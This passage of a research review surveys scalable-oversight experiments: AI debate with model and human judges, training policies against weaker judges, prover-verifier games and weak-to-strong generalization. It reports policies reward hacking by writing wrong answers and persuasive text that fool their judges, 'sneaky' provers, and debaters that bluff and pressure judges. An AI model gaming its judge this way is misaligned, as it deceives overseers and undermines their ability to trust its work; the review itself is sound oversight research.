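The checking rates are less certain than the scores because Claude Opus classified the judges' behaviour from transcripts without human verification, and each rate is based on only 51 to 89 transcripts. Still, the fall from 82% to 31% is too large for sampling error to explain, and a reviewer that was consistently too strict or too lenient would have affected both formats.

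Debate helped mostly by leading the judge to reject more wrong answers. In the three pairings where it helped, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved by the judge fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. When the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening opinion, it gave the same verdict as after a full debate 94 to 99% of the time. In a preliminary test on two of the code pairings, replacing the critic with a second consultant that had its own answer did not work as well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of one independent critique than for the value of the long, branching debates in the proofs.

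### The same debates with a better judge

Elasky and colleagues then kept the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B but replaced the 35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B. Debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge's score with a debate stayed at about 83 or 84, but its score with consultancy rose from 69 to about 81, so there was less left for the critic to add.

Part of debate's original 14.0-point gain came from the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and look for an input that made the program fail. The judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs. With simpler instructions, the 35B judge did better under consultancy and debate's gain shrank to 7.3 points, which is the safer figure for this pairing. With both the simpler instructions and the larger judge, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

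The comparison between the Qwen pairings still holds after this correction, because a gain of 7.3 points across a gap of 8.5 is much better than no gain across a gap of 13.2. However, the researchers did not repeat the Qwen3-4B test with the simpler instructions. They did repeat the gpt-oss test, and debate again made no clear difference.

Elasky and colleagues present their condition as a hypothesis that fits five pairings. Neither part of the condition held in the two pairings where debate didn't help, so the data can't show whether a judge who checks carefully would benefit from a mediocre critic, or whether a careless judge would benefit from a good one. The puzzles were also much harder for the judges than the code was, so a larger general capability gap may partly explain why debate helped on the puzzles.

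They recommend measuring the critic's lead before using debate on a new kind of task. Measuring the lead requires knowing which answers are right, so this advice is sensible where an answer key exists but much harder to follow in research planning or experimental design, the cases they ultimately care about.

Even on programming tasks, a faulty answer key can make debate look worse than it is. Two of the same researchers had earlier run experiments on BigCodeBench, a popular set of Python tasks. After a debate, judges approved 90% of the answers the benchmark had marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to the benchmark. An automated review later found at least one flaw in 57% of its tasks, such as a test that rejected programs that followed the instructions.

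### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues kept the debater fixed and changed the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after each debate.

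The study's 507 human judgements are spread across five experiments, including consultancy and group discussion. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is consistent with 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

The gain of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started well below the average for all human participants, which was about 48%, and people who start with unlucky guesses tend to do better the second time anyway. Measured from that average, the improvement is about nine points. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, close to the main group's result but not clearly better than guessing.

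The model judges started from a much higher level. These are their results when the researchers had planted no belief in them beforehand:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
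| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Two other small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also became less accurate, though not significantly. Gemma-3-4B stands out because its accuracy fell from moderately above chance to chance.

The study gives no figure for the gap. It assumes one based on the models' leaderboard rankings and people's lack of expertise in the topics. Carro and colleagues consider the gap largest for people and the small open models and smallest for the commercial models. The results do not follow that ranking in any simple way, since people and Gemma-3-4B are both far behind the debater but moved in opposite directions.

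They tentatively suggest that debate works best at an intermediate capability gap. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater, and the small models may be too weak to evaluate its arguments. But GPT-5.2, which is also among the closer judges, improved, and so did people, who are presumably the furthest from the debater.

Carro and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that debate helps judges who lack information. Most of these facts were probably in the commercial models' training data, so the debates gave those models little new information, whereas people had not seen most of the facts before. This explanation also fits the early experiments with hidden stories, but it doesn't explain why reading a debate would make a judge worse.

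The researchers also instructed model judges to hold a true or a false belief about each topic, which gave the debates more errors to correct. Accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Among GPT-5.2 judges with a false belief, accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. This is hard to interpret because the instructions asked the model to answer from its assigned viewpoint but to revise it if the reasons were strong enough. A judge that ignored a good argument may have been following the first instruction.

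### Choosing between two experts

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares debate with a more cooperative procedure, in which two consultants who disagree look for the crux, the point their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, they may keep their answer or adopt the other's, and they stop when they agree or after five rounds. In the debates, both must defend their original answers throughout.

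The researchers used 620 difficult exam questions on which the consultants disagreed and one of them was right. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B were the main judges. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Procedure | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants arguing separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

On average, the arguments did not help these judges choose between the two answers debated. Judges scored 49.2% after a debate and 19.6% alone, but a judge alone had to choose from all the options, while a debate narrowed the choice to two, one of which was always right. Picking between those two at random would have scored 50%. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard collection, judges scored only 33–44% after a debate. Either the wrong side was more convincing or the judges sometimes picked an answer that neither side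 had defended.

Disagreement resolution did better partly because it left the judge little to decide: the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer almost every time. A judge that always sided with the better consultant would have scored 64.6% without any discussion. The researchers also assume that the consultants are sincere, and acknowledge that a dishonest model would undermine both procedures. Their result is therefore more useful as evidence about combining the opinions of cooperative models than about supervising a model that might be deceptive.

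For one pair of consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the study added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the three judges by their unaided scores on each exam. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points with judges in the two higher tiers. This suggests that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to benefit much from debate, though the differences are small and come from only three judge models.

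A theorem in the accompanying theory also shows that, if the consultants' confidence is a good guide to whether they are right, disagreement resolution does at least as well as debate when the judge's capability is below some threshold. The theorem doesn't give a value for this threshold. It compares only these two procedures, so it doesn't imply that debate is worse than no help at all for a judge below the threshold.

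### Gaps that are too small and gaps that are too large

The experiments cover a wide range of gaps, but they share no common scale.

| Experiment | Measure of the gap | Gap tested | Result of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people judging | Information | A hidden story | Better than consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, models judging | Information | A hidden story | Judges more accurate |
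| Kenton and colleagues | Information and general ability | No single figure | Better than the judge alone with hidden text, mixed otherwise |
| Elasky and colleagues, code, upgraded judge | Solve rate | 0 points | 1.9 to 3.3 points better than consultancy |
| Elasky and colleagues, code | Solve rate | 8.5 to 13.2 points | 7.3 to 14.0 points better in one pairing, no clear benefit in two |
| Elasky and colleagues, puzzles | Solve rate | 31.7 and 50.0 points | 15.7 and 14.0 points better than consultancy |
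| Carro and colleagues, people judging | Lack of expertise | No figure | 16.3 points better than before the debate |
| Carro and colleagues, models judging | Leaderboards | No figure | From 5.6 points better to 24.8 points worse |
| *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* | Accuracy on disputed questions | About 45 points to the better consultant | No better than a coin flip between the two answers |

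There is good evidence that a gap can be too small for debate to help much. The judge upgrade is the cleanest test because only the judge changed, and most of debate's gain disappeared with the gap. The critic's lead over the judge alone shows this more precisely than the solve rate. Gains were large when the critic led by 12 to 19 points, small when it led by about five, as it did after the upgrade, and absent when it led by about one point or less. Debate's benefit therefore seems to shrink gradually as the judge catches up with the critic, and debate seems to do little harm once it stops helping, apart from the cost of running it.

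The evidence that a gap can be too large is weaker. The clearest sign is Gemma-3-4B's fall from 72.3% without debate to 47.5% with it. But this judge may be bad at reading debates, whoever the debaters are. Carro and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that models trained to answer questions directly may be unprepared for judging. Qwen3-4B checked fewer claims once a critic was involved, which also suggests too large a gap, but the larger gpt-oss-20B did the same across a smaller one.

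However, Gemini 3 Flash benefited from debates about puzzles on which its solve rate was 50 points lower than its debaters'. Therefore, no fixed difference in solve rate can be the upper limit for every task and judge. No one has found the limit for a single task by holding the debates fixed and making the judge steadily weaker until it does worse with the debates than without them.

Elasky and colleagues already have most of what such a test would need. They tried one other judge on the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-35B, but discarded the results because it kept getting stuck repeating itself. Cost is not an obstacle, since they estimate that all 976 debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B cost $58 to run, including the verdicts but excluding the proposer's answers.

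## Training a stronger model against a fixed weaker judge

The models in those experiments kept the same abilities throughout. Training changes the overseen model, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many such steps, the policy improves while the judge stays the same, so the capability gap widens.

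In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), the judge solved 66.7% of a set of new mathematics problems when asked for its own solutions. The policy began slightly below that level and peaked at 74.7%, about eight percentage points above the judge.

### Solving the task and pleasing the judge

A policy can raise its score by solving more problems or by writing wrong answers that the judge accepts. The second is reward hacking, and the score alone doesn't show which is happening.

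Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school arithmetic, with another model's approval as the reward. The judge saw each solution but not the right answer. These are some of the results on new problems after 150 training steps:

| Policy | Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
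| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Every judge in the table is larger than its policy. No policy got better at arithmetic, yet the judges accepted more and more answers. In one accepted solution, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The gap in task skill can therefore stay the same, or even move in the judge's favour, while the policy gets much better at fooling the judge.

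When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge caused its flat result in the table. The smaller policy still didn't clearly improve, but it stayed at about 32% rather than falling to 9%.

Skill at pleasing a judge also seems to carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill. In the Google DeepMind study, a policy rewarded for right answers earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones. The difference was far smaller when the judge gave the reward. The researchers suggest that a judge may have much the same weakness on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

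### Prover-verifier games

One response is to retrain the judge each time the policy has learned to fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. A large prover writes solutions and a small verifier scores them. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier starts afresh and learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
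2. The researchers freeze the verifier and train the prover in two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that do.
3. In the main runs, the round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions convince the verifier as well as the helpful prover's right ones.

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people given 45 seconds per solution became better at checking its work.

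Kirchner and colleagues also varied the size of the verifier, measured by the computing power used to pretrain it:

| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, solutions that are hard to check |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | Training works in much the same way throughout |
| Equal | Strong provers, but solutions that are hard to check and a verifier that doesn't become harder to fool |

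Kirchner and colleagues state both a lower and an upper limit for the capability gap, which is rare in this field. They suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the solutions at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They add that poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failures at the extremes.

The range applies to a verifier that is trained on known answers in every round. A fixed judge on a task without known answers gets no such training, so the same thousandfold gap might be far too wide for it.

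### Training a critic alongside the policy

Debate keeps the judge fixed and gives it a critic that improves with the policy. This relies on models getting better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them, an assumption that Arnesen, Rein and Michael state in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

The Google DeepMind researchers tested the idea on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They compared three formats:

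- **One turn:** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
- **Two turns:** Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides.
- **Three turns:** Alice also replies to Bob.

One model plays both roles, Alice and Bob, and the judge does not see its private reasoning. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

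They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Like macro-F1, the MCC is low for a judge that accepts nearly everything. If 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 72 of those and 23 of the 25 wrong ones, its accuracy is 74% but its MCC is only 0.08.

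In the one-turn format, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. Well before the halfway point of training, about 90% of its solutions contained text meant to sway the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge itself had not changed. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak.

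| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Gap recovered, from the one-turn result | Gap recovered, from the judge's own 66.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, one turn | 72.6% | 0% | 56% |
| Judge, two turns | 74.7% | 45% | 76% |
| Right answers | 77.3% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers report the 45% figure. The last column is calculated from their results and uses the weak overseer's own score as its baseline, as weak-to-strong research does. By that measure, even the one-turn format recovered more than half of the gap before the policy began to exploit the judge.

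The critic's two-point advantage is small, and the researchers say their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several answers to the same question as independent. They consider the lasting accuracy more important. Slower training may partly explain it, since they cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch for Alice's solutions. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held, which slower training alone would explain less well.

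Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when the researchers trained him on the right answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can therefore detect that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince a weaker judge.

### A weaker judge and a third turn

The researchers then widened the gap by weakening the judge. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems by itself.

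With the weakened judge, the one-turn format failed faster. Two turns kept the judge more reliable and produced a more accurate policy, and three turns did best on both measures. Three turns with the weakened judge produced a policy almost as accurate as two turns with the standard judge. In early tests with the standard judge, the third turn had made no difference.

An extra turn made up for most of the judge's handicap, which is encouraging. However, the debaters behaved worse than the scores suggest. Bob mainly bluffed, and Alice responded with pressure tactics of her own. The paper reports no solving score for the weakened judge, so the size of this gap is unknown.

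The researchers warn that a gap between people and superhuman AI may cause different failures from those in their experiment, because their judge and policy have similar designs and training data, unlike a person and an AI system. But they say companies may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which the experiment would match more closely.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

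*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Wells et al., 2026) reports a different result from a similar experiment, which also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with unfounded criticism, so the judge became less reliable as training went on.

The Google DeepMind researchers point to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of their problems, and they had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Difficulty may be part of the explanation, but the Google DeepMind critic also overwhelmed the judge until the researchers imposed word limits. Both experiments therefore suggest that the rules of the debate matter as well as the size of the capability gap.

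The critic may not need training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and keeping those that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, and also selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference. In preliminary runs, however, the Google DeepMind researchers found that an untrained critic was no better than none.

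The two results may be compatible, because Arcadia Alignment's method can only pick from solutions the model already writes, while real training can discover new ways to fool a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment's main tests also covered only 28 questions.

### Is it the gap or the judge?

Wang tried to separate the effect of the capability gap from that of the judge's own quality, using 12 combinations of policy and judge. Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up less deeply fooled, and this initial ability predicted how deeply they were fooled better than the gap did. In one planned comparison, a judge 6.3 times the size of its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a judge 4.9 times the size of its policy.

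Twelve combinations are too few to settle the question, as Wang acknowledges. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment hardly tests the case scalable oversight is meant for, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. It does show that size is a poor guide to a judge's reliability. Three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from different developers, differed widely in how badly the same policy fooled them.

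Letting the judge reason before it decides may help, but policies can still learn to fool it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking, while those trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to a stronger judge. The researchers had trained the smaller judges on the stronger judge's preferences but had not used it to reward the policies directly. Wang reports that the policies achieved these gains partly by writing adversarial outputs that fooled the stronger judge too.

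### Training until oversight fails

Some researchers have trained directly against a judge past the point of failure. In one version of the prover-verifier game, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier and stopped each round when its accuracy fell below 20%. The accuracy of one of Wang's policies fell from 33% to 2% while its judge came to accept every answer. The Google DeepMind runs with a critic and the standard judge ended with accuracy still close to its peak, so they don't show how much more training or how much wider a capability gap that format could withstand.

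A developer would want to stop before this happens. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a possible rule from a simplified model of training. Let J be the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If p is the policy's share of wrong answers, η the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards, then p changes at the rate

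−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Only J can be negative, so its sign determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common during training. If J is positive, they become rarer and a poor judge only slows learning, but if J is negative, they come to dominate. Rad and colleagues confirmed this on programming tasks by adding random errors to the rewards.

The rule would be to mix in problems with known answers, measure J regularly on the policy's current answers, and stop training when J is no longer clearly above zero. Kirchner and colleagues ended their rounds at a similar point, when wrong solutions scored as well as right ones. Measuring J only at the start is not enough, because all of Wang's judges began well above zero and several policies trained against them still got worse. Those policies learned to exploit the judges' systematic errors, whereas the errors that Rad and colleagues added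 were random.

The measurement also needs a fairly large sample. If the judge accepts 90% of 200 right answers and 80% of 200 wrong ones, J is 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.07. An average can also hide problems. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a study of imperfect tests for computer programs, the overall figures looked harmless, but close to half of the wrongly given reward went to code with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks.

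Stopping training as soon as the judge starts to get worse would be too cautious. Wells and colleagues' policy was still improving at that point, which is possible as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Developers also have few known answers for calculating J on the tasks where they most need a judge.

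## Weak-to-strong experiments and the gaps they covered

A policy that trains against a judge can keep trying answers until it finds wrong ones that the judge accepts. Weak-to-strong training avoids this problem because the teacher labels a fixed set of examples once and never scores the student's work. The main risk is instead that the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers.

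Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the founding experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They argued that a weak teacher's labels might only need to draw out what a strong student already knows. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably already has some sense of whether a program does what the user asked.

### Teacher, student and ceiling

The researchers make the weak teacher by training a small pretrained model on correct labels for part of the data. The teacher then labels another part for the strong student to train on. A second copy of the student's model trains on correct labels to give the strong ceiling.

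The performance gap recovered is then

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

### What PGR leaves out

The same PGR can leave very different shortfalls between the student and the ceiling, as these invented figures show:

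| Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Shortfall, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 90% | 0.5 | 15 |
| 86% | 88% | 90% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 60% | 65% | 70% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 60% | 88% | 100% | 0.7 | 12 |

PGR rises from the third row to the fourth, but the shortfall more than doubles. This could happen whenever a developer keeps the teacher and moves to a larger student, so a rising PGR doesn't prove that oversight is keeping up.

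In Burns and colleagues' image experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was 56.6% accurate. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. They recovered 58% and 42%, respectively, of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and their own ceilings (the PGR). The more accurate student therefore had the lower PGR, and it also fell further short of its ceiling, by 10.7 points compared with 3.0.

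PGR is also unreliable when the starting gap is small. With a teacher at 86% and a ceiling at 90%, a one-point error in measuring the student changes PGR by 0.25. With a teacher at 60% and the same ceiling, that error changes PGR by about 0.03.

A PGR of zero is a failure point in one sense, because the student is then no better than the overseer alone. But a positive PGR doesn't show that the labels helped, because the strong model might have done better without them. Burns and colleagues found cases of this in chess, where some strong students with much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model did with no puzzle training. To find a failure point, researchers therefore need the student's score before training, the absolute scores afterwards, and tests at several different gaps.

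They also need correct labels to calculate the ceiling, and developers won't have those for work that no human can evaluate.

### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude. When they describe a teacher as "GPT-2-level", they mean a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

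The experiments used three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted into yes-or-no questions. In the chess task, the model received the moves of a game so far and had to give the best next move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred.

| Task | PGR with plain training on the teacher's labels | As the student grows and the teacher stays the same |
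|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more across small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | PGR stays roughly level |

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, which is the study's most encouraging result. But the trends differed across the three tasks, even though the models came from the same family and covered a similar range of compute. Weak labels therefore cannot stop being useful at the same compute gap for every task.

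The chess results come closest to showing a gap at which weak-to-strong training fails. With the smallest teachers, student accuracy hardly rose with student size. Burns and colleagues do not say how large the gap must be for this to happen. In reward modelling, PGR was low even when the student was only slightly larger than its teacher, so narrowing the gap would do little to raise it.

The poor result on reward modelling is especially important because reward modelling is the task closest to an overseer's work. Burns and colleagues left the next step, training a chatbot against the resulting reward model, to future work. That step would favour outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes, as training did with the policies in the judge experiments, so even a high PGR would not show that the reward model is safe to train against.

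Longer training can make the student worse. In reward modelling, when the capability gap was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper on when students copy their teachers' errors, cites similar evidence that, in other language models, adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage even when the capability gap was large.

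### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues' most successful change was a confidence loss, which mixes the student's own opinion into the label it trains on:

training label = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own verdict.

The labels are probabilities, and the student's prediction is rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being right, while the student's prediction rounds to 1. With α = 0.75, the highest value the researchers used, the training label becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training then pushes the student towards "right", although the teacher rated the answer as probably wrong. The researchers raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the teacher's labels dominated at the start.

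With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level teacher typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This is a large improvement, but the student still performs well below GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

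When the capability gap between teacher and student was small, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training. This may be because the loss reinforces the student's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher. That is more likely when the student is much more capable than the teacher.

The method also relied on knowing roughly how many answers should be "right". Because the researchers had balanced their datasets, they set the cut-off so that half of each batch counted as "right". They acknowledge that this is practical only when there are few possible labels. The confidence loss did not work on the chatbot preference data.

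For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues also first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without telling it which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. It brought PGR to about 30–40% when combined with stopping training at the best moment, which again requires correct labels. They suggest that the extra training makes the task more salient to the student, so the teacher's labels can more easily draw out what it knows.

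### Several small steps instead of one

Bootstrapping replaces one wide gap with several narrower ones. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next, and so on up to the largest.

Suppose the first teacher solves 20% of chess puzzles, and three larger models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if they trained on the correct moves. If the teacher trains the largest model directly and the student recovers only 5% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.05), the student solves 23%. If the teacher instead trains the smallest of the three, each student trains the next larger model, and PGR is 0.4 at each step, the students solve 28%, 41% and 56%.

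Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping with two intermediate models and a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and student accuracy kept rising with size instead of levelling off. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. They explain that PGR on those tasks had not fallen as the gap widened, so there was less to gain from smaller steps.

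So bootstrapping can extend the range of gaps for a task like chess, where the trouble comes from the width of the gap. But one student's mistakes become the next student's labels, a risk that a single step doesn't have. In the conference version of the paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) leave open whether repeated rounds could cause model collapse, in which models deteriorate from training on other models' outputs.

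### Why superhuman models may be harder to supervise

Burns and colleagues point out two differences between their experiment and the future case, both of which could make their results too optimistic.

Superhuman models may imitate their supervisors' errors more easily than the students in the weak-to-strong experiment did. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing is probably very good at predicting what a person would say, including when that person is wrong. The students had no comparable training in predicting the small language models that supervised them, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did.

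One experiment made the teacher easy to imitate by adding its verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training. With the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although this varied a lot between tasks. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared even though the capability gap hadn't changed.

The pattern of the teacher's errors matters for a similar reason. In another test, the researchers made enough correct labels wrong to match a real teacher's error rate. They chose the examples at random, by greatest length, or by how sure the strong ceiling was about them. The results varied widely even though every set of labels was equally accurate. Random errors often did little harm because there was no pattern for the student to learn. The student quickly picked up errors on the longest examples,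 which were easy to learn.

Human errors also follow a pattern, since they tend to fall on hard questions. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by training models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on average, including on some puzzles harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, however, they did about the same as without this training, or slightly worse. A supervisor who gives perfect labels for everything they understand may therefore still fail to bring out a model's ability on problems they don't understand.

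The other difference is that many of the language tasks had probably appeared in the pretraining data in some form, such as simple science questions on internet forums, so the students had already seen people do them well. Superhuman skills won't appear in human writing, and may be harder to draw out. Giving the largest models five worked examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning them, which is some evidence that the skills for the language tasks were easy to draw out.

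The image experiment addresses this concern because its students had learned from pictures without category labels, yet recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. This is good evidence that weak labels can draw out knowledge a model has never seen expressed as answers. But people can sort pictures into categories very well, so the experiment doesn't show that the same is true of concepts people don't have.

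### A gap of four orders of magnitude

Burns and colleagues never name a gap that they expect to be too large. The closest they come is in an appendix on the assumptions behind using their method in OpenAI's superalignment plan, where they suggest that the method may need to bridge only "at most (say) 4 OOMs of effective compute", a factor of 10,000. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.

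This figure is a stated but loose range, and the word "say" shows that it is only an illustration. It describes how far the method might have to reach, not where it would break down. The experiments covered wider gaps in ordinary compute, but PGR in reward modelling was already low at much smaller ratios, so they don't show that the method works up to 10,000.

It is also unclear how to apply the figure to people, because it compares the pretraining compute of two models from the same family and a human supervisor has none. Burns and colleagues suggest a check that would avoid this problem by having eight- or nine-year-old pupils label data for today's strongest models. They also list as an open question whether researchers can use trends at smaller gaps to reliably predict errors across many orders of magnitude.

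### Replication with open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the language experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher (Qwen1.5) and an 8-billion-parameter student (Llama 3). The student is 16 times the size of the teacher, which is a compute gap of about 256 times by EleutherAI's rule of thumb that compute grows with the square of model size.

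PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets with room to improve. On four others, all the models were already almost perfect. This confirms the basic effect with models from two developers, but only across a fairly small part of the original range.

The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the overall difference could be due to chance. EleutherAI points out that the original study also found little effect at these model sizes, so the result doesn't contradict the large gain with GPT-4. There was no consistent benefit from other changes, such as having the student relabel its training data for a fresh copy or removing examples on which a simple classifier disagreed with the teacher.

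EleutherAI concludes that developers would still need a source of correct answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision to check whether a student has generalized as intended. These experiments use the answer key for that check.

### Training on a weaker model's replies

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tested chatbots that write full replies instead of answering yes or no. Its method first gives a weak model extra training on preferences between replies, then generates replies by favouring words that this training made more likely. The stronger student model trains on these replies, then learns to prefer them to its own.

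The figures below are average win rates on two collections of user requests. The weak models have 3 billion parameters, and the students have 7 billion (Qwen) or 8 billion (Llama).

| Model | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model before the preference training | 22.8 | 21.8 |
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Student after plain training on that weak model's replies | 23.4 | 14.1 |
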